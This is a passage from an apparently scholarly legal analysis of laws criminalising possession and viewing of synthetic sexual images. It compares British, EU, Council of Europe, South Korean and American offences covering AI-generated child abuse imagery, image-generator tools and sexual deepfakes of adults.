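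Harm is only one step in a proportionality test. A judge who accepts a doubtful link between images and abuse can still find at a later step that the law covers too much, and can strike down the excess and leave the rest in force. This makes it less risky to defer to the legislature on harm.

The courts have limited the offence in different ways. The Swedish judges held that a drawing had to be realistic to be criminal, while the Canadian judges did not require realism but protected a person's own private work. Light punishment has mattered in several cases, though more under sentencing law than as a condition of the offence. *Senneville* concerned cruel punishment, not free expression, and the Strasbourg judges in *Karttunen* noted that no penalty had been imposed but did not say that the conviction depended on this.

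### Whether the standard stops anything

Critics of the Canadian standard can argue that almost any offence would pass it. If the state can win even when some studies suggest a danger and others suggest the reverse, a legislature needs little more than a plausible claim of harm. The Court had already applied the standard to obscenity involving adults, so a government could try to use it to justify a possession offence in case D. Better research might not help a defendant. The finding that men convicted only over images rarely commit contact offences afterwards would add to one side of a disagreement that, under *Sharpe*, does not defeat the state's case.

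Supporters reply that the alternative is to demand proof nobody can produce, because the necessary experiment would be unethical. When the evidence is inconclusive, somebody has to bear the risk of being wrong, and *Sharpe* puts that risk on possessors because the potential victims are children. Supporters can also point out that the later steps of the test made thirty-eight drawings lawful in Sweden and let Canadians write and draw what they like for themselves.

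This reasoning deals well with marginal cases, but less well with the central one, a realistic picture of a child who does not exist. The Swedish judges examined the cartoons at length but dealt with the realistic drawing in a few sentences. McLachlin considered imaginary children mainly when she interpreted the word "person", and then protected only those who create the pictures themselves. Neither court asked in any detail what the state gains by punishing a man who keeps such a picture. If someone else made it, he cannot say that it expresses his own thought. He then has little except his privacy to weigh against the ban, and a modest fear of harm can outweigh that.

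## British and European Union possession offences for synthetic images

In Britain, someone who keeps a realistic sexual picture of an invented child can go to prison for up to five years, even if they made it themselves and never showed it to anyone. Parliament made this rule in 1994, when few people could have produced such a picture convincingly. It has since made it an offence to possess sexual drawings of children, some pornography of adults and, in 2026, some image generators. The European Union's 2011 directive requires member states to punish possession of realistic images of invented children, but lets them exempt people who make the images only for their own use. Negotiators agreed on a replacement in June 2026, and the European Parliament's lead negotiator expects it to remove that option.

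### Pictures that look like photographs

The two main English statutes are the Protection of Children Act 1978, which covers making and distributing indecent images of children, with a maximum of ten years in prison, and the Criminal Justice Act 1988, which covers simple possession, with a maximum of five. In 1994 Parliament extended both statutes from photographs to pseudo-photographs. If a picture mainly gives the impression of a child, the law treats it as showing a child, even if parts of the body look adult.

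The English wording is close to the "appears to be" wording that the American Supreme Court struck down in *Ashcroft*. The English offence is also wider than American obscenity law, because the picture only has to be indecent. Jurors judge indecency by ordinary standards of propriety. The offence has no equivalent of *Miller*'s third condition, which protects works of serious value, though a possessor can argue that he had a legitimate reason to have the picture.

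It therefore makes no difference in case A whether the child exists, or in case B whether anyone abused the child to make the picture. The offence also covers an altered image that no longer looks like a photograph, because since 2008 the 1978 Act has included tracings and other images derived from photographs.

English law has no private-use exemption, and it may treat the maker of a private image more harshly than a collector. English courts count downloading as making, but under the sentencing guidelines, judges treat a simple download as possession. Creating an original image counts as production, which carries much heavier sentences. Someone who generates a picture for himself would probably be sentenced for production, and so more heavily than someone who downloaded the same picture. By contrast, the Supreme Court of Canada in *Sharpe* treated a person's own private work as the least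 dangerous kind.

The British approach makes prosecution easier because an offender cannot avoid conviction by claiming that a photograph of real abuse was AI-generated, though the claim may affect his sentence. But enforcing a possession offence means searching private devices. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, border officers who reasonably suspect that a traveller's phone contains CSAM can require him to unlock it. A government factsheet on the Act reports that about 80% of travellers agreed in trials where they could refuse. Officers examined 44 devices, and 70% yielded useful intelligence, a third of it relevant to child protection. The sample is small, and the figures do not separate synthetic images from photographs.

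### Drawings, and pornography of adults

Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, the offence that Ost analysed, covers "prohibited images" of children that do not look like photographs, such as drawings and cartoons. The image must be pornographic and grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. It must also focus on a child's genitals or anal region or show one of a list of sexual acts. The maximum sentence is three years, and the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service, must consent to each case. Section 62 criminalises possessing such a picture but not drawing it, although an artist who draws one also possesses it.

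Section 63 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, which is mainly about adults, makes it an offence to possess "extreme" pornography. It followed a campaign by the mother of Jane Longhurst, a teacher whose killer had visited violent pornographic websites. The offence covers explicit and realistic portrayals of life-threatening acts, acts likely to cause serious injury to the breasts, genitals or anus, sex with corpses or animals and, since 2015, rape. As under section 62, the image must also be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The maximum sentence is three years for images of life-threatening acts, serious injury or rape, and two years for the rest.

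The offence depends on what the image portrays and on whether a reasonable person would think the people in it were real, so the acts do not have to have happened. It covers scenes staged by consenting actors and, on the same wording, realistic pictures of people who do not exist. Britain therefore already punishes possession in a small part of case D, where *Stanley* would protect an American at home.

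The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds three more pornography offences, each covering possession and publication. The first covers images of strangulation or suffocation. The second covers penetrative sex between close relatives, or people pretending to be close relatives, including step-relations and foster relations if one of the people is under 18 or pretending to be. The third covers sexual activity involving someone who is under 16 or pretending to be. It includes films in which a young-looking adult plays a child, which the US Supreme Court wanted to protect in *Ashcroft*. The pretence has to be believable, so a plainly middle-aged actor in school uniform would not count.

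Like section 63, all three offences require a realistic image in which the people seem real, and the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to prosecutions. They are wider than section 63 in that the image need not be grossly offensive or obscene.

Parts of the new offences fit synthetic images badly. A court decides whether two people are related or under age by considering the image together with any accompanying sound or information. Actors have real ages and families, but generated figures have neither, so a caption may be the only thing that makes two synthetic adults brother and sister. Possessing the picture could then be an offence with the caption but lawful without it.

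The other feature is a defence for people who took part in the act. A couple who film themselves in consensual strangulation can keep the film, provided that nobody suffered non-consensual harm. Someone who possesses a generated picture of the same act cannot use this defence because he did not take part in anything, so he has less protection than the couple even though nobody was at risk. Parliament may have wanted to discourage a dangerous practice by keeping pictures of it out of circulation, but that reason applies much better to publishing an image than to keeping one. The only remaining justifications for criminalising possession of a synthetic image that nobody else sees are legal moralism and the claim that such images degrade women as a group.

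By 25 August 2026 the government had not brought any of the three offences into force. The table lists the British possession offences, including two that cover things other than images.

| Offence | What it covers | Maximum for possession |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Justice Act 1988, section 160 | Photographs and pseudo-photographs of children (case B and realistic images in case A) | 5 years |
| Coroners and Justice Act 2009, section 62 | Obscene drawings, cartoons and other unrealistic images of children | 3 years |
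| Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, section 63 | Extreme pornography, including realistic synthetic images of adults | 3 years, or 2 for some acts |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 104 | Pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation | 2 years; not in force in August 2026 |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 106 | Pornographic images of sex between relatives, real or pretended | 2 years; not in force in August 2026 |
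| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 107 | Pornographic images involving someone under 16, real or pretended | 3 years; not in force in August 2026 |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 72 | Software made or adapted to create sexual images of children | 5 years; not in force in August 2026 |
| Serious Crime Act 2015, section 69 | Manuals on abusing children; the 2026 Act adds manuals on creating CSAM | 3 years; addition not in force in August 2026 |

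### Possessing the generator

Under section 72 of the 2026 Act, it will be an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator" (CSA stands for child sexual abuse). This means a thing, such as a program, data or an online service, that someone has made or adapted for creating sexual images of children or helping to create them. These images include pseudo-photographs and the prohibited images in section 62. The Scottish version leaves out prohibited images because section 62 does not apply in Scotland.

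Prosecutors will have to prove that the accused had the thing and that somebody had made or adapted it for this use, but not that he ever used it. He will have a defence if he proves that he neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was, or that somebody sent it to him unasked and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

English law already divides the burden of proof in this way for images, as in *Okoro*, but the rule is harder on someone who possesses software. A person can see what a picture shows by opening it, but has to run an image model to see what it produces. Much will depend on what a reasonable person would have inferred from the file's name and source. Where a full burden would be unfair, English judges have sometimes read "prove" in such defences as requiring the accused only to produce some evidence, and they could do the same here.

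Unlike the offence of possessing indecent images, section 72 has no general defence of legitimate reason. It protects the intelligence agencies, Ofcom (the communications regulator) and people preventing or investigating crime. A university researcher who tests models for this ability would need authorisation under a separate power in the Act, in force since June 2026, that lets ministers create defences for approved testers.

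The government's reason for the offence is that AI-generated CSAM was already illegal to make, possess and distribute, but the models that offenders had adapted to produce it were not. According to the factsheet, some offenders sell these models for large profits.

A supply offence would deal with the sellers, so possession needs its own justification. The best one concerns models that someone has adapted to depict a particular child. The factsheet cites a web page the IWF found that links to models depicting 128 named victims of abuse. A person who keeps one of these models has more power over the child's sexual likeness than a person who keeps a single altered image, because he can make new images whenever he likes. The argument from control that supports a possession offence in case B therefore applies at least as strongly to possessing the model.

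The justification is weaker for a model that produces only images of invented children. Possessing the model could lead to harm only if the possessor used it and the images then contributed to harm. Ashworth's objection to punishing people for what they may later decide to do therefore applies even more strongly to possessing the model than to possessing the images. Parliament could reply that nobody acquires such software by accident or for another purpose. That is a fair answer if the software has no other use, which is why so much depends on the words "made or adapted".

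The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at people who optimise models specifically for this purpose. The wording of section 72 should exclude a general image model that some users misuse, because nobody made the model for that use. The difficult cases will be models adapted for adult pornography that also produce sexual images of minors. Section 72 does not specify whose purpose counts, or whether producing such images must be the model's main purpose.

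The new offence will add little against someone who has used the model and kept the results, since prosecutors can already charge them with making the images, which carries up to ten years in prison. It will matter more when the police find a model but no images. Oddly, possessing software for making obscene cartoons of children will carry up to five years in England, while possessing the cartoons themselves carries up to three. The same Act's offence on tools for making fake intimate images of adults covers making and supplying the tools, but not possessing them.

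In countries that strongly protect private reading and viewing, a ban on the tool may be easier to defend than a ban on the image. An American state could argue that an adapted model is an instrument, like the firearms whose possession states may still punish under *Stanley*, and not something a person reads or watches. Opponents could reply that American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, and that banning the only practical means of making an image indirectly bans the image.

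### "Realistic images" and the private-use exemption

A European Union directive binds governments rather than individuals. Each state writes the directive's minimum rules into its own criminal law and may go further. The 2011 directive covers pictures of real children, pictures of people who appear to be children, and "realistic images" of a child, the category that includes case A. The maximum prison sentence must be at least three years for production and at least one year for possession or access. Cartoons fall outside the definition, so states may permit or punish them.

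Under the private-use exemption in Article 5(8) of the directive, a state may choose not to punish the production and possession of a realistic image if four conditions hold. The possessor must have produced the image himself, solely for his private use, and without using sexual material showing a real child or a person who appears to be a child. There must also be no risk that the image will spread.

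The directive's exception, like the Canadian one for a person's own private work, protects the maker and not the collector. But its conditions are harder to satisfy, particularly for someone who uses an image generator.

The condition about source material may exclude many generators, depending on what it means to use material "for the purpose of its production". On a narrow reading, the condition covers only what the user put into the software, while on a broad reading it also covers the pictures used to train the model. A model that someone adapted with photographs of abuse should fail the condition on either reading. An ordinary model whose training data contained a few such photographs among billions would fail only on the broad reading, and its user would usually have no way of knowing they were there.

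The condition about spreading is also hard to apply, because any file on a phone or networked computer might spread. If courts required no risk at all, the exemption would protect almost nobody. If they required only reasonable care and no plan to share the image, it could cover most people who generate such images at home, a group the drafters presumably did not expect to be large.

The exemption does not mention access, so it does not protect someone who opens a synthetic image that another person made. Article 5(7) lets states decide whether to criminalise pictures of people who look underage but were in fact at least 18. Generated figures have no actual age, so that choice does not extend to them.

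### The Budapest and Lanzarote Conventions

Two earlier Council of Europe treaties give governments more freedom. The Council is a human rights organisation that is separate from the European Union and has many more members.

The 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires states to criminalise several kinds of conduct with CSAM on computer systems, and its definition of CSAM includes realistic images. But a state can make a reservation, a formal statement that it will not accept part of a treaty. It may exclude realistic images entirely, so that even distributing them need not be a crime. It may also decline to punish possession of any CSAM, including photographs of real abuse. When the United States joined, it accepted the provision on realistic images only as far as its Constitution allows, so *Anderegg* is consistent with its obligations under the treaty.

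The Lanzarote Convention of 2007 brought the access offence to Europe. It allows a narrower reservation on images of children who do not exist. A state may leave their production and possession unpunished, but must still punish distributing or procuring them, which includes downloading. Unlike the directive's exemption, this reservation does not require that the possessor made the image himself, that he keeps it only for private use or that it is at no risk of spreading. A state could therefore choose not to punish a man who kept synthetic images that strangers had sent him unasked, but not one who had downloaded them. European Union members cannot go that far, because the directive is stricter.

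Governments negotiated texts on this subject in 2001, 2007 and 2011. Each left them less choice than the one before, and none was written with software that produces realistic images on request in mind.

### The recast directive

The European Commission proposed a new version of the directive in 2024, and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position that December. The Council's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains a strong argument against any exemption. Its preamble describes access to such material as "often the first step towards hands-on abuse", whether the abuse depicted is real or "simply realistic". It also refers to an argument that sexualised material representing children is itself a form of child sexual abuse.

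Yet the governments wanted to keep an exemption. According to the IWF's *EU Parliament leads the way in tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the Council's position would have allowed people to possess AI-generated CSAM for "personal use". This is hard to reconcile with the preamble, because a government that believed the material was often the first step towards abusing a child would have no good reason to let people keep it.

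The preamble's claim goes well beyond the evidence, since Baskurt and colleagues found that people whose only known sexual offences involved images rarely had a new contact offence on record. The argument that the material is itself abuse is a version of the group claim about dignity. It is a reason to condemn the images, but not a reason for the state to punish someone who keeps an image that he made and nobody else has seen.

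The IWF also objected on enforcement grounds. Its *No Loopholes* points out that a generator can produce unlimited images, and asks how the authorities are supposed to tell personal use from distribution. The question is reasonable, but prosecutors already have to draw that line when they charge people with possessing images in order to distribute them. The objection is stronger against the condition that there be no risk of an image spreading, because the police could rarely check this without searching the device and the owner's accounts. People would then have to undergo an investigation into their private lives to benefit from an exemption meant to protect privacy.

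The European Parliament took the opposite position from the Council in June 2025, by 599 votes to 2 with 62 abstentions. According to its *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* (2025), it wanted the definition to cover realistic images of children however they were made, including with AI. It also wanted possession for private use to carry a maximum sentence of at least two years in prison, double the current requirement, and distribution a maximum of at least four.

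Jeroen Lenaers, the Dutch member who led Parliament's work, told Euronews (2025) that AI-generated material would count the same as real abuse material. One of his reasons was that the models "need to train on real child sexual abuse material". That is true of models that offenders adapt with such material, but nobody has shown it for image generators in general. His other reason was that moving on from AI-generated material is a very small step, a claim the preamble also makes.

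By March 2026 the two sides had agreed in principle on the directive's scope and some key definitions, and negotiators expected AI-generated content to become a specific offence, according to Agence Europe's *Reform of CSAM directive takes shape at end of third interinstitutional negotiations*. The two sides reached a full agreement on 22 June.

Parliament's view on possession seems to have prevailed. Lenaers (2026), in *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online*, wrote that possessing AI-generated material had been a grey area in some member states and would become illegal across the Union. The IWF (2026), which had campaigned for this change, also reported that the new directive criminalises possession of such material. Both are summaries by supporters of the change, and the legal wording could still leave a small exception, for example for hand-drawn work. But a broad exemption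 for personal use would contradict both accounts.

The agreement also creates offences concerning AI systems built to make CSAM. The IWF lists designing, adapting, distributing and supplying such a system, but not possessing one, which section 72 of the British Act also covers. Lenaers says the new offence targets a system's design and the intentions behind it, which is close to the British government's assurance to developers. The directive also covers manuals on abusing children, and the European Parliament lists possessing them among the new offences.

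The directive was not yet law in late November 2026. Parliament's civil liberties committee approved the agreed text on 4 November, but Parliament and the Council still had to adopt it formally, according to BILL's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, an automated tracker of European legislation. The Commission said the directive will enter into force twenty days after its official publication, in a statement on the agreement that the Spanish documentation centre CDE Almería republished as *La Comisión acoge acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*. Even then, the conduct will be a crime only in member states whose own laws already cover it or have been changed to do so.

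### What would change in Austria and Sweden

Austria is one of the states that wrote a private-use exemption into its criminal code. Section 207a has excused a person who makes or possesses a realistic synthetic image of a minor aged 14 or over for their own use, if there is no danger that the image will spread. The last condition closely follows the directive.

Suppose a man in Vienna generates a realistic sexual image of an invented fifteen-year-old and keeps it on his laptop. Under Austria's exemption, he commits no offence if the court accepts that the image was in no danger of spreading. If the figure looked twelve, he would be guilty, because the exemption does not cover younger children. If the final directive contains no private-use exemption, Austria will have to repeal its own, and possessing either image will be an offence.

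If Austria ended its exemption, it could not punish someone for having kept an image before the change. But possession continues for as long as the person has the file, so they would begin to commit an offence on the day the new law took effect unless they had deleted it. People who relied on the exemption would therefore need a clear warning and time to delete their files.

Sweden would have less to change. Its exemption covers only private drawings made by hand, so AI-generated images probably fall outside it already, and Sweden might have to remove it only for realistic drawings. Cartoons like most of those in the manga translator's case should remain a matter for Swedish law. The main doubt is about the words "reproductions or representations", which Parliament wanted to add after "realistic images" in the definition. If courts decided that a representation did not have to be realistic,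 the directive would cover cartoons too, and Swedish judges could no longer use the reasoning that acquitted the translator.

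## Sexual deepfakes of adults: South Korea's viewing offence and countries that stop at making or sharing

Since October 2024, a person in South Korea who watches a sexual deepfake of an adult can go to prison for up to three years, even without saving or sharing it. Most other countries with laws on such images punish only making or sharing them. Case C involves a real victim who is not a child, so the Korean offence raises the question of whether the reasons for punishing possession also apply when the victim is an adult.

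### The Telegram cases

In 2020, South Korea made it a crime to distribute sexual deepfakes or to make them for distribution. The law did not cover people who made them only for themselves or who only watched them.

Several cases in 2024 showed how many people were watching sexual deepfakes. Two graduates of Seoul National University made about 2,000 deepfakes over nearly three years and distributed them in dozens of Telegram groups that they ran, according to *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a report by 백 and 박 (2025) for the women's foundation of Gyeonggi Province. The deepfakes showed 61 women, twelve of them from the same university. At Inha University, fifteen men used photographs of seventeen female students to make about ninety deepfakes, which they shared some 270 times. They also circulated forged identity cards with the women's personal details.

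That August, a list of schools whose pupils might be victims spread online. Ko Narin, who investigated the groups for the newspaper Hankyoreh, found one with more than 2,000 members for pupils at a single school, according to CBS News' *South Korea set to criminalize possessing or watching sexually explicit deepfake videos*. A group that size needs only a few people to make the images, and most of its members presumably just looked. Police received 964 reports of sexual deepfakes between January and late October 2024, up from 180 in all of 2023.

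### What the amendment punishes

The National Assembly passed the amendment on 26 September 2024 by 241 votes to none, with eight abstentions. It took effect on 16 October, when the government published it. Anyone who possesses, buys, stores or views a sexual deepfake now risks a fine, which can reach 30 million won (about $22,500), or a prison sentence of at most three years. The amendment also raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing one from five years to seven, and removed the requirement that the maker intended to distribute it. Distributing deepfakes online for profit now carries at least three years in prison.

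South Korea therefore punishes making, sharing and viewing sexual deepfakes. It punishes a person who makes a deepfake and never shows it to anyone as severely as a person who distributes one, and more than twice as severely as a person who views one made by someone else.

The definition covers any photograph, video or recording of a person's face, body or voice that someone has edited against that person's will into a form that may arouse sexual desire or cause shame. The image does not have to be obscene, or even realistic, so a crude collage could qualify. But the offence requires an existing recording, so, as 백 and 박 point out, it does not cover a picture that software produces without any original, even if everyone can recognise the woman in it. It also does not cover a post that puts a woman's ordinary photograph next to a stranger's sex video to suggest that she is the one in the film.

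The report also recommends a new offence for people who keep a genuine sexual film after the person in it has asked them to delete it. At present, a man commits no crime by keeping a sexual film that his former girlfriend agreed to make, but he does if he keeps a fake one of her. If the wrong is controlling someone's sexual likeness against her will, as the argument from dignity suggests, keeping the genuine film is at least as bad.

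### The word "knowingly"

The sharpest dispute in the Assembly was over the word "knowingly". On 25 September the legislation committee approved a text that punished only people who "knowingly" stored or viewed sexual deepfakes, according to The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment for possessing or viewing deepfake sex* (2024). Supporters of the word feared that the law would otherwise punish people who did not know what they were storing. Others objected that it would clash with the terminology of existing law. The next day the opposition, which held a majority, proposed deleting the word, and the full Assembly agreed.

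The change confused the press. Daum's *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024) still described the law as aimed at people who knowingly view deepfakes. The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* concluded that someone could now be guilty without knowing a video was a deepfake.

The second reading probably goes too far. Under South Korea's Criminal Act, a person who does not know the facts that make an act a crime is not punishable unless a statute says otherwise, and the amendment does not. The Assembly had also used the same wording, without "knowingly", when it banned possessing and viewing secretly filmed sexual images in 2020. Adding the word to the new offence could have suggested that the older one required less knowledge.

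Deleting "knowingly" may still matter in borderline cases. Korean courts generally treat a person as acting intentionally if he recognises that something may be the case and accepts it. A man who watches a video despite suspecting that it is fake and that the woman in it never agreed could therefore be guilty. An explicit "knowingly" would have given him a better defence. The problem is harder than with images of children, because a picture does not show whether an adult consented.

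### Whom the police have caught

Police figures do not show how often police arrest someone under the new offence only for viewing. Between November 2024 and October 2025, officers caught 3,557 suspects in cybersex crimes of all kinds, 48% more than in the year before. Of these, 1,438 were in deepfake cases, including cases with images of children, according to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025). The Korea Herald reported that 895 of the deepfake suspects, about 62%, were teenagers. Officials attributed part of the rise to the wider law, but people who made images without intending to distribute them also became liable in 2024, so the viewing offence may not explain much of the rise.

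From 17 November 2025 to 31 October 2026, the police caught 3,430 people and detained 148 of them, according to the television news report *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반 가까이가 10대…딥페이크는 60% 육박* (성, 2026). The daily rate hardly changed from the previous campaign, which caught slightly more people but lasted sixteen days longer. Teenagers again made up nearly 60% of deepfake suspects.

Halfway through that campaign, the police said that deepfake offences had fallen from a year earlier, and credited the stricter law and their own enforcement (장, 2026, *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*). But by August 2026 the media regulator had more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos up for review, already more than in all of 2025 (The Korea Herald, 2026, *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure*). Better detection might explain the increase, as might a move to foreign sites where the police catch fewer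 people. Neither figure gives much reason to think that punishing viewers has reduced demand.

The individual cases in the news mostly involve people who made deepfakes. In September 2026 a court sentenced a Chinese student to eighteen months for making more than 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues (Park, 2026, *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues*). The same month, police detained a Seoul police officer accused of making more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew. Investigators also found about 2,600 deepfakes in his possession (Jung, 2026, *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*). Here the possession charge adds to charges of making and distributing, much as possession charges usually do in American cases over images of children.

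Police counted sellers and viewers separately in one earlier operation. In 2024, officers south of Seoul caught three teenagers who had sold deepfakes through a Telegram channel and 24 customers, all in their twenties or younger, who had bought and watched them. These customers were a small part of the audience that the new offence was meant to reach. Police announced the case a week before the Assembly voted, so the customers must have broken some other law, most likely the one on sexual images of minors.

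### From real women to invented ones

The Constitutional Court does not seem to have ruled on the viewing offence as of December 2026. Its 2015 decision on sexual depictions of fictional minors offers some guidance. Deepfakes should be an easier case for the government, because they depict real people and the dissenters in 2015 doubted the link to real victims. But none of the 2015 cases involved someone who had only viewed the material, so the Court has yet to weigh a viewer's privacy.

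Representative Huh Young and nine other members of the ruling party have proposed a bill in the Assembly that would extend the deepfake offences to realistic sexual images of people who do not exist. Makers and distributors would face up to seven years in prison, and people who possess, buy, store or watch the images up to three, according to Jung (2026), in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*. By August 2026 the bill had reached a subcommittee for detailed review.

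The sponsors want to close a gap exposed by a court case in Goyang, near Seoul. Prosecutors accused a man of sharing AI-generated images of nude women in a Telegram group. His lawyer said the women were imaginary, and the court acquitted him because the evidence did not establish that there were real victims. Legislators could address that problem by changing the rules of proof for people who distribute such images. Punishing viewers as well would create a general possession offence in case D, where there is no victim and no child. South Korea already bans distributing obscene material online, so this would be a smaller change there than in most democracies, but the reasons for punishing viewers would still be morality or the degradation of women as a group.

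### Laws that stop earlier

Outside South Korea, the main disagreement is over whether to punish someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it to himself.

In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence, from February 2026, to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent or to ask for one. Sharing such images was already a crime, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 then added an offence of making or supplying the tools to create them. The offence of requesting a deepfake is the closest English law comes to punishing demand. A man who asks a stranger online to undress a photograph of his colleague is guilty even if the stranger never does it, because he has tried to have a new image made. Someone who only views such an image on a website commits no offence.

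The 2025 Act seems unlikely to make viewing a deepfake a crime, because Parliament wrote separate offences for creating, requesting and sharing deepfakes and none for looking at them. It would become a viewing offence if English judges read "create" as they have read "make" in the law on indecent images of children, where a person who deliberately calls up an image on a screen "makes" it. Possessing a deepfake is already a crime in Britain, however, if it realistically portrays rape or another act covered by the extreme pornography law, whether or not the woman in it is real.

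The European Union's minimum rules are narrower. Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states to punish people who produce a sexual deepfake and then make it accessible to the public without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states must also criminalise threats to do so. Someone who makes the image and keeps it, or shows it to one friend, can fall outside the minimum. Member states have until June 2027 to comply and may go further.

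The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 targets publication. It covers a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a genuine picture, so unlike the Korean law it leaves out crude fakes. Publishing one of an adult without consent carries up to two years in prison, and threatening to publish one carries up to eighteen months. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Some states go further. Texas has punished the production of sexual deepfake videos since 2023, and *H.B. No. 449* widened that offence to other visual depictions.

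In Australia, federal law punishes sharing with up to six years in prison, or seven if the person who shared the image also made or altered it. In 2025, New South Wales made producing such images an offence in itself.

| Law | Making one for oneself | Sharing | Possessing or viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Up to 7 years | Up to 7 years; at least 3 if online for profit | Up to 3 years |
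| England and Wales | An offence, as is requesting one | An offence | No offence, except for extreme pornography |
| New South Wales | An offence | An offence | No offence |
| Texas | An offence | An offence | No offence |
| Australia (federal) | No separate offence | Up to 6 years; 7 for a sharer who made the image | No offence |
| United States (federal) | No offence | Up to 2 years for publishing | No offence |
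| European Union minimum | States may choose | A crime if public and likely to cause serious harm | States may choose |

The EU has also banned AI systems for "nudification", which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced. It is part of the AI Act, which regulates companies and other professional users and generally does not cover people who use AI for personal purposes. A company that offers such an app therefore breaks the Act, but whether its customer commits an offence still depends on national criminal law.

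A government that wants fewer deepfakes may prevent more of them by stopping one app than by prosecuting its users one at a time. Stopping an app doesn't affect images that already exist or software that people run on their own computers.

### The argument over viewers

The demand argument is stronger here than for wholly synthetic images, because every new deepfake wrongs an identifiable woman. The three teenagers who sold deepfakes did so because people paid for them. In the free groups, the reward is an audience. Cho Seung-no, a Seoul police officer, said that many young suspects had treated these acts as entertainment to share among friends (Jung 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*). In a survey of 2,145 secondary pupils in November 2024, 55% thought that people made sexual deepfakes as a joke. People who make them as a joke want others to laugh,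 so viewers are part of the reason for making the images.

Supporters also argue that each viewing injures the woman again. Victims in South Korea hear from acquaintances who have seen the images, and from strangers who found the victims' personal details alongside the images. In one account that a support agency uses for training, a colleague told a woman he had come across a sex video of her. The rumour spread through the company, and she eventually resigned. Her video was genuine and secretly filmed, but a convincing fake could do the same damage. When the pupils were asked what they feared most about becoming a victim, 72% chose the endless spread of the image and 60% chose people believing it was real.

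These injuries mostly come from what viewers do afterwards. The colleague harmed the woman by telling her and others, and a law against harassment could deal with that. A silent viewer adds to her injury less directly, because part of her distress is knowing that people she will never identify are looking at her. The injury is real, but any one viewer's share of it is hard to measure.

Critics of the Korean offence worry first about people who see a deepfake without choosing to. In the same survey, 4.7% of pupils, about a hundred, had seen one. Just over half of these had found it on an online community site, 11% had been shown it on a friend's phone, and 9% had seen it in a group chat with friends. The amendment has no defence for someone who promptly deletes or reports an image, so a pupil who sees one in a group chat can rely only on prosecutors being unable to prove what he knew. It also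 has no exception for journalists, so a reporter who repeated Ko's investigation would have to look at the material and then rely on the general defence for legitimate professional conduct.

The second worry is over-reach. Most suspects in deepfake cases are teenagers, and Cho said that many had not realised they were committing a serious offence. The threat of three years in prison does little to deter people who don't know about it, and speakers at the same forum called for better education. Evidence for a viewing offence is also hard to get. Cho's colleagues had sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign platforms and received answers to 58%. GZERO Media's *South Korea banned deepfakes. Is that a realistic solution for the US?* reports that experts doubt a ban on viewing can be enforced. In practice, the police will mostly find people who saved or bought images, because viewing alone leaves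 little trace.

The arguments for the offence are therefore strongest against buyers, who pay for new images, and people who knowingly keep a deepfake they could delete, and weakest against someone who looks once. The Korean amendment sets the same maximum penalty for all of them and leaves judges to distinguish between them.

### Whether an American state could copy the offence

Nearly every American state punishes people who share real intimate images without consent, and several state supreme courts have upheld these laws. A state that wanted to punish viewers would look to those rulings first.

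In *State v. VanBuren*, heard by Vermont's highest court, a woman had opened a man's Facebook account, found nude pictures another woman had sent him, and posted them on his page. In *People v. Austin*, from Illinois, a woman had found her fiancé's messages with a neighbour and sent nude photographs of the neighbour to his relatives. In *State v. Casillas*, from Minnesota, a man had used his former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a sex video of her and sent it to dozens of people. In *State v. Katz*, from Indiana, a man had secretly filmed his girlfriend during sex and sent the film to a former girlfriend.

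All four courts upheld the laws. The courts in Vermont, Minnesota and Indiana applied strict scrutiny. The Illinois court used a lighter test because it saw the law as a privacy rule, comparable to the protection of medical records.

The judges' assessment of the images is the part of their reasoning that applies best to viewing. They thought that private people's intimate pictures contribute almost nothing to public debate, so the Constitution protects them less strongly than political speech. This holds whether someone sends the picture or looks at it, though a satirical deepfake of a politician would be a harder case. The need for consent also applies to viewing.

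The harm to victims is harder to use as a reason for punishing viewers. The judges described women who had lost jobs, relationships and their sense of safety because other people saw the pictures. A state could argue that being looked at is part of this harm, so each viewer contributes to it. But each defendant had helped put the pictures in front of an audience, which a person who only views them has not done.

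The courts' reasons for calling the laws narrow mostly do not apply to viewing deepfakes. Vermont's statute required an intention to harm, harass, threaten or profit, which a viewer usually lacks. The judges also relied on the woman's reasonable expectation that the picture would stay private. Vermont's court upheld the statute but dismissed the charge against VanBuren because the state could not show that the woman reasonably expected privacy from a man with whom she was not in a relationship. A deepfake made from a public holiday photograph breaches no such expectation, so on these precedents even a ban on sharing deepfakes is harder to defend than a ban on sharing genuine pictures.

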